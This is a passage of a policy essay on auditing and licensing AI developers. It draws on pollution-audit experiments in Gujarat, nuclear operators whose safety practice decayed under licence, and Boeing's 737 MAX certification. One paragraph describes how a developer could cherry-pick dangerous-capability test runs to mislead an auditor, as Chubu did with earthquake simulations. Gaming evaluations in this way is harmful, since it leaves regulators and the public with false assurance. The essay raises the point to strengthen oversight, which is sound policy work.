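The methods that correct for selection would fail first. Matching needs a large pool of uncertified companies that resemble the certified ones, and a developer with unusual funding, leadership and models may have no good match. If every developer obtained a certificate, there would be no comparison group. Researchers could compare each developer before and after certification, but its models, staff and safeguards would have changed so much in that time that the certificate's effect would be hard to isolate.

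Researchers could get more data by counting smaller events within each company, such as access rights that should have expired, safety tests that staff skipped before a release, or days taken to fix a known weakness. A developer might produce hundreds of these in a year. If companies, or divisions of one company, were certified at different times, researchers could check whether the counts fell after each certification. This would be the most practical way to learn whether certification changes how a developer works, although hundreds of events at one company would still reflect the same few managers, so they would not be equivalent to data from hundreds of companies.

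The counts would also have to come from someone other than the developer, or at least from records an outsider could check. Otherwise a company that looked hard for its own mistakes would appear worse than one that did not.

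## What makes auditors report truthfully: field experiments

An outside audit is useful only if the auditor reports what they find. Most auditors have a reason not to, because the company they audit chose them, pays them and can replace them next year. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed how auditors got their work and had other people repeat the auditors' measurements.

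### How plants in Gujarat bought their audits

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit to the state regulator every year. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports the readings. The scheme had formal safeguards. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

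Plants hired and paid their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit cost around 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator trusted the reports so little that its review of them was mostly a formality.

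### The experiment

Duflo and her colleagues worked with the regulator on a new system for 2009 and 2010. Their study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, and they randomly chose about half for the new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, which covered the cost of the work and a modest profit.
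- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a recheck, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

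The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare auditors' accuracy under the two systems.

### How much the auditors misreported

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles in chimney gas. They reported readings for 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where a reading passes without looking suspiciously low. The rechecks found only 19% of plants in that band and 59% over the limit.

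Misreporting was also common across the full set of air and water pollutants. Auditors under the old system reported about 85% of readings as within the limit, but the rechecks found that only 56% were. If the rechecks were right, auditors must have passed at least 29 of every 44 readings that were over the limit, so a pass was weak evidence that a plant was clean.

| All pollutants | Plant chooses and pays the auditor | Assigned auditor, central fee, rechecks |
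|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to rechecks | 56% | 62% |
| Share of over-limit readings that auditors passed | At least 65% | At least 14% |
| Chance that a reading was really within the limit if the auditor passed it | At most 66% | At most 92% |

The last two rows are derived from the first two and are limits rather than estimates, because errors in opposite directions could cancel out. By Duflo and colleagues' own measure, the new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some misreporting remained, since auditors put 39% of plants in the narrow band for particles, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

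The new system changed how individual audit firms reported, and did not just attract more honest ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems. On average, the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. An AI regulator that vetted auditors for integrity but let developers choose which to hire could therefore still get misleading reports.

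### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution could be due to chance. The size of the average effect depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduced the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, which was still statistically significant.

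The reductions in pollution came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. Plants at more than ten times the limit received a closure notice or lost their power supply in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for plants less than 50% above it. So truthful reports reduced pollution mainly where a bad report was likely to bring a severe penalty. A truthful audit of an AI developer might similarly change little if no one had the power or will to act on a bad result.

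### Which of the changes mattered

The experiment cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the new system got all four. There were too few plants to test each change separately. The researchers also expected the changes to depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business, even with a central fund. If auditors were assigned but badly paid, they might still skip the measurements. If they were well paid but no one rechecked their work, they could take the extra money and keep reporting as they had before.

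There is weaker evidence on the separate effects of two parts, the accuracy bonuses and the rechecks. At plants in the new system, reported pollution had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more truthful, although something else could have changed at the same time. Rechecks may also have improved accuracy. When the colleges started visiting plants in the old system, auditors who had recently had a client rechecked reported more accurately at those plants.

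Two years may also be too short to show how well the system would last. Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the rechecks could eventually collude with the auditors.

### Safety inspections in California

Government inspectors' income does not depend on the companies they inspect. California's workplace safety regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 firms inspected this way with 409 similar firms that were not.

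Levine (2012) testified to Congress that inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs, and that the reduction in injuries seemed to last at least five years. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or firms' chances of survival.

The study used workers' compensation claims to count injuries, rather than employers' own logs, because inspectors often make firms keep better records. In the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled after the federal regulator fined a few of them for poor record-keeping.

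The study's researchers did not know which firms had been in the random draw, so they chose comparison firms by industry, region and size. A US Department of Labor review therefore classed the study as nonexperimental, despite its title, and rated its evidence "moderate". The study's main finding has held up, however. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied a federal programme that allocated some inspections at random, and found that each one led to 9% fewer serious injuries over the next five years.

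These studies show that outside inspection can make workplaces safer. But all the inspectors worked for the government, so the results may not apply to auditors hired by the companies they inspect.

Levine also warned Congress against judging a voluntary scheme by the record of its members. The federal regulator runs a programme that recognises employers with good safety practices, and its members have injury rates far below average, but they need low rates to join and stay in. Suppose 100 average firms adopted the programme's methods and the methods did nothing. Injuries would still fall at some firms by chance, only those firms could join, and the programme would appear to work. If a certificate for AI developers required a clean incident record, the records of certified developers would likewise not show whether the scheme worked.

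### What predicts how many violations an auditor records

Factory audits for clothing, toy and electronics brands provide evidence on a much larger scale, though none of it is experimental. These audits can fail badly. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan as meeting a standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows, hazards that the standard prohibits.

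*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. It compared audits of the same factory at different times, so lasting differences between factories could not explain the results. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations of rules on matters such as child labour, wages and fire safety.

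| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, not the brand | 0.6 fewer |
| At least one auditor had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| Each extra training course taken by the team's most trained member | 0.14 more |
| An all-female team instead of an all-male one | 0.35 more |
| An unannounced visit | 0.2 more, which could be chance |

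More experienced teams also recorded more violations, up to a point, but a graduate degree made no clear difference. This modestly supports training AI auditors in how to audit rather than relying on their academic qualifications.

No one repeated these audits, so a higher count of faults is not necessarily more accurate; a strict auditor might record trivial faults that a sensible one would overlook. The effect of who paid is fairly credible, because the brand nearly always decided whether it or the factory would pay, and the auditing company's staff told the researchers that this decision did not depend on the factory's record. The effect is small, at 8%, perhaps because the brand usually still chose which factories to audit, so the factory had less control than the plants in Gujarat did.

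The finding about returning auditors creates a dilemma for auditing AI developers, since an auditor may need months to understand how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in complex settings it may be better to assign an auditor for longer than a year. A fixed term of a few years, which the developer could neither shorten nor extend, would let an auditor get to know the company without having to please it.

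Surprise visits may help less than expected. In *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys*, Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 12 Danish hospitals to unannounced accreditation visits and 11 to announced ones. The unannounced visits were no better at detecting problems. With only 23 hospitals, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. It also did not examine whether surprise visits improved safety culture, as *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety* points out.

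### When no one can repeat the measurement

The Gujarat researchers could identify false reports because the colleges could measure the same pollutants at the same outlets a few days later. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* notes that in other settings it is generally not possible to observe whether auditors' reports are truthful.

Some parts of an AI developer can be rechecked in a similar way. A second auditor could check a random fifth of the first auditor's findings about who has access to the model weights, or rerun some of the safety tests on a saved copy of the same model. The regulator could then pay auditors for accuracy, as in Gujarat.

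If two auditors disagree about a developer's safety culture, such as whether staff feel free to delay a launch, no instrument can settle the matter. The second auditor would also be interviewing people who had already heard the questions and might have discussed their answers.

Even trained inspectors with a written code often disagree. In a randomised trial in the Seattle area, half of the food safety inspectors spent one day a week for 16 weeks inspecting alongside a colleague, and each independently scored violations. They disagreed nearly 60% of the time about identical conditions, according to Stanford Law School. The exercise made inspectors more consistent and led them to cite more violations, so comparing assessments might also improve audits of safety culture. But auditors can agree and still be wrong. If a regulator paid them for matching a second opinion, they would have a reason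 to write what they expected a colleague to write.

Other parts of the Gujarat system would not need a repeatable measurement. Under ISO's arrangements the audited company picks its certifier, as plants picked their auditors under Gujarat's old system. A regulator could instead assign auditors to AI developers and pay the auditors from a levy on the industry. This would go further than some proposed AI laws, which only require auditors to be independent. It would remove an auditor's main reason to flatter a developer, but there are few developers and probably few qualified auditors, so the two sides would soon get to know each other. The regulator would also have no equivalent of the colleges' rechecks to show whether auditors had become more truthful about safety culture.

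## Nuclear operators whose safety practice decayed under a valid licence

Government nuclear inspectors do not have the conflict of interest that Gujarat's auditors had. American operators cannot choose or dismiss their inspectors, some of whom work on site all year. Yet operators in the US and Japan have let their safety practice decay for years, or deceived their regulator, while holding a valid licence. Official inquiries later reconstructed several of these cases, including what the regulator thought of the company at the time.

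### Davis-Besse's corroded reactor

In March 2002 FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, found a pineapple-sized hole in the lid of the plant's reactor vessel. Acid had eaten through six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick to hold in the pressurised water that cooled the core. The lining wasn't designed to hold that pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If it had given way and the back-up systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

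GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the investigative office of the US Congress, examines why the NRC missed the corrosion at FirstEnergy's Davis-Besse plant. NRC inspectors concluded that the corrosion had gone on for at least four years, and the agency preliminarily estimated that the reactor lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months. During those years FirstEnergy had a valid operating licence, and the NRC considered it a good performer. In April 2000 the agency began colour-coding its ratings, from green for acceptable performance to red for the most serious problems. Davis-Besse received only green ratings until the corrosion was discovered.

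The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps to control the nuclear reaction. It was leaking through cracks in the tubes that pass through the lid, and the leak left many traces:

- Unexplained leakage from the cooling system rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8 in 1998. FirstEnergy repaired a faulty valve in 1999, but the rate then settled at 0.15 to 0.25, at least two and a half times its old level.
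- Staff had seldom needed to clean the air coolers. Between late 1998 and May 2001 they had to remove acid deposits from them 28 times.
- Radiation monitors, whose filters normally lasted a month, clogged hundreds of times between 1998 and 2002. The filters also collected rust.
- In 2000 a FirstEnergy official, by his own account, showed an NRC inspector photographs of rust-coloured acid deposits on the lid itself.

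The inspector did not remember the photographs, but said he would not have thought them significant. The inspectors at the plant knew about the other signs but did not know what they meant, so they did not alert the NRC specialists who might have understood them. The leak was also well within the legal limit of 1 gallon a minute, which the NRC had set in 1973 based on what instruments could measure at the time. FirstEnergy later calculated that the crack responsible for the hole had leaked only 0.025 gallons a minute.

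Davis-Besse's good reputation reduced the scrutiny it received. The NRC's regional office was busy with plants that had worse records, and between 1997 and 2000 it had no senior engineer assigned to Davis-Besse for a total of more than a year and a half. The colour-coded system also limited inspection reports to issues of more than minor significance, so the leakage and rust disappeared from them.

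At FirstEnergy, the restart schedule had come to limit how much safety work staff could do. In 2000 they stopped cleaning the lid before they had removed all the acid, because the plant was due to restart, yet company records stated that they had finished. Staff also had to inspect the lid through openings five inches by seven, because FirstEnergy had spent more than a decade putting off a modification that would have let them inspect it properly, mainly to avoid the cost. Employees who reported a fault often had to fix it themselves, and they did not always enter faults in the tracking system.

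The hole at Davis-Besse was discovered late. In 2001 another plant found dangerous cracks in the same kind of tube, and the NRC asked similar plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year or explain why they could wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until Davis-Besse's next refuelling, in spring 2002. NRC staff concluded that the plant failed four of the agency's five safety principles, and drafted an order to shut it down. But the agency believed it needed direct proof of a leak, which it could get only by shutting the plant down. It compromised on a shutdown in mid-February 2002, although by its own estimate the delay raised the annual chance of core damage by about 1 in 18,500. That was more than five times the increase at which its guidance would normally rule out a change, and GAO's consultants thought the estimate was too low. According to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel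 Head Degradation*, workers then found the hole by chance while repairing the cracks.

### Whether the NRC assessed safety culture

The NRC did not directly assess safety culture at Davis-Besse before 2002. It had removed an assessment of management from its inspection guidance in the early 1990s. In 1998 its commissioners considered developing a new one, but decided to infer the quality of a plant's management from the plant's performance and stopped funding work on a method for judging management. By 2004, at least five other countries, including Canada and Finland, were assessing safety culture at their plants or reviewing operators' own assessments.

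The NRC's reasoning was nearly the opposite of the argument for certifying AI developers. It looked at results because judging an organisation seemed difficult and intrusive, and the results stayed good until the organisation had already failed. Davis-Besse is weak evidence against organisational assessment, because the NRC had not assessed the organisation in the relevant sense. It is better evidence against licensing a company for its competence and then monitoring only its results.

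Once the plant was shut, the NRC had a strong position because FirstEnergy could not restart the reactor without its approval. The agency required a safety culture assessment as well as a new lid. FirstEnergy replaced the plant's managers and spent about $640 million on the shutdown, including buying electricity elsewhere. In its November 2003 survey, about 17% of staff and contractors still said that management cared more about cost and schedule than about resolving safety and quality issues. The NRC carried out a further inspection because several important departments had answered some questions more negatively than in March 2003 (NRC 2004). It allowed the plant to restart in March 2004, on condition that outsiders assess its safety culture every year for five years.

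### Millstone and the warnings its managers ignored

Millstone, a three-reactor plant in Connecticut, had a poor reputation long before it shut down. In the late 1980s its owner, Northeast Utilities, expected competition to push down electricity prices and decided to cut costs. An independent auditor later concluded that managers had chosen to run the plant close to the regulatory minimum, deferring maintenance and letting a backlog of repairs grow. *The Strategic Destruction of Northeast Utilities*, by MacAvoy and Rosenthal, describes how the company met many of its cost-cutting goals despite extreme resistance from employees, regulators and the public.

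GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1997) gives an example from 1993, when workers discovered a leaking valve in a high-pressure steam line. They tried about 30 times over 74 days to fix it without shutting the reactor down, and eventually made it worse. The NRC's senior inspector at the plant had recommended a shutdown, but his regional managers overruled him because they saw no legal basis for one. The NRC later fined the company $237,500.

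Unlike FirstEnergy, Northeast Utilities received repeated warnings about its problems. An internal task group reported in August 1991 that employees and managers lacked respect and trust for each other. Outside evaluators hired by the company found in 1995 that attitudes still hindered identifying and fixing problems, and an internal report in January 1996 criticised an "arrogant" management style. An NRC review group later found that managers had not tolerated dissent for at least several years, and that some employees had suffered discrimination for raising concerns. NRC (1996) quotes the group's conclusion that "none of the findings of this team are new."

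Millstone also had a formal system of internal checks, which partly worked. The NRC had approved the company's quality assurance programme, though it later called the programme's implementation ineffective in an order. The company's auditors were generally good at finding weaknesses, according to the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1997), but managers were often slow to respond and did not fix everything. An assessor who checked only whether the company had a competent internal audit team could therefore have passed Millstone. Checking what managers had done about some old audit findings would have been more informative.

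When the company rearranged the storage racks in a used-fuel pool in 1978 and again in 1988, the design called for small holes in the pipework to stop water from siphoning out. The work instructions left out the holes, and the company did not notice until August 1995. By 1996 the NRC had found that Millstone had been operating outside its approved design for many years. The NRC's chairman admitted that the agency had been too quick to stop inspecting plants against their designs.

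The NRC was slow to act on what it did know. Its senior managers first discussed Millstone's decline in 1991 but did not put the plant on the agency's "Watch List" of poor performers until January 1996. Even then, they put it in a category for plants still authorised to operate. Each time the company announced a reorganisation or an improvement plan, officials gave it more time. The agency's inspector general described these plans as "grandiose" and found that NRC staff took a year or two to judge whether one had worked.

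The company shut all three reactors in late 1995 and early 1996. In June 1996 the NRC ruled that none could restart without the commissioners' approval. It also ordered the company to hire outsiders to verify its repairs and to oversee how it treated employees who raised concerns. Those overseeing employee treatment needed the NRC's approval and had to report to the agency and the company at the same time. In May 1998 all three reactors were still idle, according to an NRC meeting transcript, and the oldest never ran again.

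The NRC fined the company $2.1 million in December 1997 for what it called a "deficient safety culture", while noting that the violations had not harmed the public. The NRC estimated that a shutdown cost $249,000 to $310,000 a day, so the fine equalled the cost of about a week of shutdown.

### Tokyo Electric Power

Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), Japan's largest nuclear operator, had three serious failures in two decades and reformed itself after each of the first two. In August 2002 Japan's nuclear safety agency disclosed 29 suspected cases, dating back to the 1980s, in which TEPCO had falsified inspection and repair records, sometimes to hide cracks in reactor components. An inspector who had worked for General Electric, a TEPCO contractor, had reported the falsification to the government in 2000, and officials told TEPCO who he was. TEPCO's president and chairman resigned, and by April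 2003 the company had shut all 17 of its reactors for checks.

In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could strike its Fukushima Daiichi plant, which stood about 10 metres above the sea. Managers commissioned further study instead of building defences, and did not tell the regulator about the figure until March 2011, four days before a wave of roughly that height flooded the plant. Three reactors melted down. The following year, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and TEPCO.

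The third failure is especially relevant to organisational certification, because Japan's new Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) had explicitly judged TEPCO fit to run a reactor again. It did so in 2017, after the company committed in writing to putting safety ahead of profit. In September 2020 an employee at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant entered the control room using a colleague's identity card. The NRA later found that the plant had lacked adequate substitutes for faulty intrusion detectors. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel there, which prevented any restart, and did not lift the ban until December 2023.

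### Hamaoka's earthquake data

Chubu Electric, another Japanese utility, has admitted manipulating earthquake data for its only nuclear plant, Hamaoka. The plant stands where seismologists expect a very large earthquake, and the company shut its reactors in 2011 at the government's request. To restart two of them, Chubu had to estimate the strongest shaking possible at the site, which determines how strong the buildings and equipment must be.

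Chubu told the NRA that it had simulated 20 sets of seismic waves and chosen the one closest to their average. A committee of outside lawyers found that employees had first picked the set they wanted, then selected 19 others to make it look average. According to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), at least 208 of the 225 suspect assessments involved false explanations, concealment or other improper practices. The committee lacked the records to judge the other 17, according to Xinhua's *报告证实日本核电站地震评估造假* (2026).

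A reviewer could easily miss this kind of manipulation. Suppose a company ran 200 simulations with an average peak of 1,300 units, but wanted to report 1,000. It could submit one simulation that peaked at 1,000 and 19 others scattered evenly around that value. A reviewer who averaged these 20 would get about 1,000 and find nothing wrong, and would need to see the 180 omitted simulations to detect the manipulation. An AI developer could do the same with tests of a dangerous capability by running many versions and submitting a reassuring selection, so an auditor should ask for a log of every run.

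In September 2023, after a nine-year review of the Hamaoka plant, Japan's nuclear regulator, the NRA, accepted Chubu's figure for the maximum earthquake shaking. Chubu had begun falsifying the data behind that figure by about 2012, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026), and senior managers had dismissed employees' warnings in 2019 and 2021. A whistleblower then alerted the NRA, which suspended its review in December 2025. ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026) reports that top managers had made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the permit team over delays. The investigating committee did not link the president or the chairman directly to the manipulation, but both resigned, and Chubu withdrew its restart applications.

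In November 2026 Chubu Electric submitted an improvement plan and announced action against seven former executives. It asked one former president to voluntarily return half of six months' pay, according to *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026).

Hamaoka differs from the American cases in two ways. Its reactors were not running, so the false data did not put anyone in immediate danger. The manipulation also began before Chubu applied for the review, which makes it closer to decoupling than to drift.

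### How a licensed operator decays

| Case | Regulator's view at the time | Early warning inside the company | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse | Good performer, with only green ratings from 2000 | Leakage, acid deposits and rust from 1998 | An inspection in 2002 that the NRC requested after another plant found cracks |
| Millstone | Known to be declining from 1991, but not on the Watch List until 1996 | Internal report in 1991 | Employees' complaints and NRC inspections in 1995 and 1996 |
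| TEPCO's inspection records | No action before the tip-off | Staff knew about the cracks they were hiding | A contractor's former inspector told the government in 2000; disclosure followed in 2002 |
| Hamaoka | Earthquake figure accepted in 2023 | Employees' warnings in 2019 and 2021 | A whistleblower alerted the regulator in 2025 |

The cases follow a similar course, usually starting with pressure to produce. FirstEnergy wanted its reactor back on schedule, Northeast Utilities wanted cheaper electricity, and Chubu wanted its permit. These are legitimate aims that healthy companies share. Problems begin when a safety task threatens the schedule and someone finds a way to avoid the task.

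People then get used to the exceptions. Davis-Besse's staff came to treat the repeated cleaning of air coolers as routine maintenance instead of a warning sign. At Salem, a New Jersey plant that GAO examined alongside Millstone, staff found in January 1995 that a valve would not open automatically. The rules allowed them three days to fix it before shutting down, but they ran the reactor for more than four months because they could still open the valve by hand. After enough such exceptions, a new employee may have no way of knowing what normal operation should look like.

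Internal challenge also weakens, for different reasons in different companies. At Davis-Besse, employees who reported a fault could end up having to fix it themselves. Millstone's auditors kept reporting, but managers did little about many of their findings, and some employees who complained suffered for it. At Hamaoka, senior managers heard the warnings and rejected them. All three companies may have kept their reporting channels and audit procedures, which an assessor would see first.

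The regulator's indicators stay good while safety practice decays, partly because the company supplies many of them. GAO's 1997 report mentions two reactors with similar indicators, one on the NRC's list of good performers and the other on its Watch List. The NRC official who had studied them thought that managers of the better plant were reporting more of their problems. Indicators also miss problems that stay below their thresholds, as Davis-Besse's leak did while acid ate through the reactor's lid.

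Good indicators can then lead to fewer inspections, which makes hidden problems last longer. Suppose each inspection has a 10% chance of revealing a hidden fault. With six inspections a year, the fault has about an 8% chance of surviving four years undetected. If the regulator cuts inspections to three a year because of the plant's good record, that chance rises to 28%. The FAA's inspection formula has a similar weakness because it counts only known problems.

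An AI regulator could look for the earlier steps by asking a developer to list every waived safety test and temporary workaround, with the date each began, and treating old ones as a bad sign. It could also set up a confidential channel for employees, since insiders exposed both of the Japanese falsifications. The channel would have to protect employees' identities better than the one that revealed who TEPCO's informant was.

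### What regulators changed, and whether it worked

After Millstone, the NRC required every nuclear operator to confirm that its plants still matched their approved designs. In 2000 it also replaced its old system of plant ratings, which critics considered inconsistent and too subjective, according to *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*. The new colour-coded system, which gave Davis-Besse its green ratings, made inspectors' judgements more consistent but left inspectors less room to record a vague worry.

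NRC made another round of changes after Davis-Besse. Its internal review, the *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, made 51 recommendations, and the agency accepted nearly all of them. It trained inspectors to recognise acid corrosion, required operators to examine reactor lids more thoroughly, and told inspectors to check five years of records for recurring problems. GAO expected some of the new checks to add at least 200 hours of inspection per reactor each year. It thought the same kind of corrosion was now unlikely to recur, but that a different problem could still go unnoticed.

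GAO also wanted the NRC to develop a way of assessing safety culture, but the NRC refused, arguing that this would involve it in managing plants. It later changed its position, and in 2006 GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* described the agency as taking its "first major step" on safety culture. Inspectors began to note when several findings at a plant had a common cause, such as poor decision-making or a failure to fix known problems. The method is cautious because it still depends on inspectors finding specific faults first, but it gives the regulator some warning that an organisation is getting worse.

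It is hard to tell whether these changes worked. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* cites clear long-term evidence that American plants have performed better since 2000. Safety culture oversight may have contributed, but so may newer equipment, more experienced operators and the closure of weaker plants. There is no comparison group of plants that the NRC oversaw in the old way.

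The NRC now regards the improvement as a reason to inspect less. In March 2026 its commissioners approved changes that, together with others from 2025 and a proposal for security inspections, cut routine inspection hours by 38%. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explains that the agency dropped five inspection procedures that had found few problems and moved their most important requirements elsewhere. The commissioners kept a regular inspection of how well plants find and fix their own faults, but it will go from four inspectors to two and from four areas to one, according to Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*. This inspection is the part of routine oversight most likely to reveal the kind of decay seen at Millstone.

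The cuts may prove harmless, and a regulator that never rewarded good performance would waste effort. But inspection hours also fell by more than a third between 1995 and 2001, while the reactor lid at Davis-Besse was corroding. In 2000 the NRC dropped its inspection procedure for corrosion control programmes, which inspectors had rarely used because they had higher priorities.

Japan made a larger change in 2012, when it created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) as a regulator independent of the ministry that promotes nuclear power. The NRA was tougher than its predecessor, including with TEPCO at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. But it also accepted Chubu's earthquake figure after nine years of review, so independence and thoroughness were not enough to detect that the company was choosing its data dishonestly.

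### How typical these cases are

Any large industry will have some failures, so these cases cannot show how often safety practice decays at licensed operators. The US had 110 licensed reactors in 1997 and 104 in 2004, and GAO judged in 1997 that the industry's overall safety performance was good and improving. No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island in 1979, a period of roughly 4,700 reactor-years.

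Operating for 4,700 reactor-years without a meltdown is a good record, but it does not rule out a worrying level of risk. If the true chance of a meltdown were 1 in 1,600 per reactor each year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in that many reactor-years. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would average one meltdown every 16 years.

Less severe trouble was common. In the 11 years to 1997, the NRC put 41 reactors, or 37% of the fleet, on its Watch List. Its senior managers discussed another 43 without listing them, so they had formally raised concerns about roughly three-quarters of American reactors at some point. Many of these concerns were probably minor, and the list was unreliable because it could overstate a plant's problems or miss them. The Cooper plant in Nebraska never appeared on it, although its owner shut it down in 1994 because of long-standing safety failures.

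Japan's record is harder to dismiss as a few bad examples, because TEPCO and Chubu, which have both admitted to falsifying safety records or data, owned 20 of the country's 54 reactors in early 2011. Three of TEPCO's reactors melted down that March.

The licence also gave regulators the means to intervene. The NRC kept Davis-Besse shut for two years and Millstone for longer, and made both owners accept outside scrutiny of how they treated their staff. The closures were a much stronger penalty than a fine because idle reactors were so expensive. But the NRC was reluctant to shut a plant that was running. By 2004 it had ordered an operating plant to close only once in its 28-year history, in 1987, after finding control room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. At Davis-Besse and Millstone it used its strongest powers only after the reactors had stopped.

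An AI regulator would have even less opportunity to act in this way. Reactors have to stop regularly for refuelling, and the regulator can use each stop to inspect them and refuse a restart. A developer's models can run without a break, so a licence would need to create such opportunities, for example by requiring permission before each major training run or release.

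## Approved manufacturers that departed from their approved systems: Boeing and PIP

Manufacturers can also depart from a system that an outside body has approved, and customers then use the products they make. Boeing has held delegated certification powers from the FAA since 2009, and kept most of them as its safety practice weakened. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant maker, held a European quality-system certificate while it filled implants with silicone that was not approved for that use.

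### How flawed software passed through Boeing's delegated unit

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some flight conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle at which the aircraft met the oncoming air. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS until the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

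The FAA had planned to review MCAS itself but delegated final approval to Boeing late in the process, according to Insurance Journal (2020). It also gradually delegated approval of the rest of the aircraft. The Columbian reported that the FAA had delegated 28 of the 87 detailed certification plans by late 2013, 79 of 91 three years later, and all of them by March 2017, when it certified the aircraft.

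Boeing had greatly increased the power of the MCAS software to push the nose down. The FAA's own test pilots knew this, but the FAA engineer who recommended delegating the system did not. Boeing's formal risk assessments of MCAS reached the FAA only in November 2016 and January 2017, more than four years into a five-year process. AIN (2020), an aviation news outlet, reported that FAA managers did not consider this timing unusual. By then, a reviewer who found a serious problem would have had to ask for changes to a nearly finished aircraft.

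Boeing's delegates, the employees who acted for the FAA, were supposed to prevent such gaps. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes several occasions when they did not:

- In 2013 a delegate agreed with a plan to avoid presenting MCAS as a new function, which Boeing feared would mean more certification work and pilot training.
- Four delegates knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA.
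- In 2016 a delegate raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, both of which contributed to the crashes, but did not pass them on to the FAA.
- Another delegate knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft with a cockpit alert that did not work, although the approved design included it.

In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the delegates who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report in harsher language than other inquiries used, but they acknowledged that some of these failures to speak up broke no FAA rule. In 2021 the Transportation Department's inspector general (DOT OIG) concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the process did not ensure that Boeing's delegates were independent enough.

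An auditor who checked only whether everyone followed the process might therefore have passed the 737 MAX. But some of the concealment was more serious than a gap in the rules. In a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only pilot who stood trial.

An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it relied on an early description of a system when deciding to let the developer's staff approve changes to it. If the developer later gave the model more powerful tools, someone would need to reconsider that decision.

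### What the expert panel found in 2024

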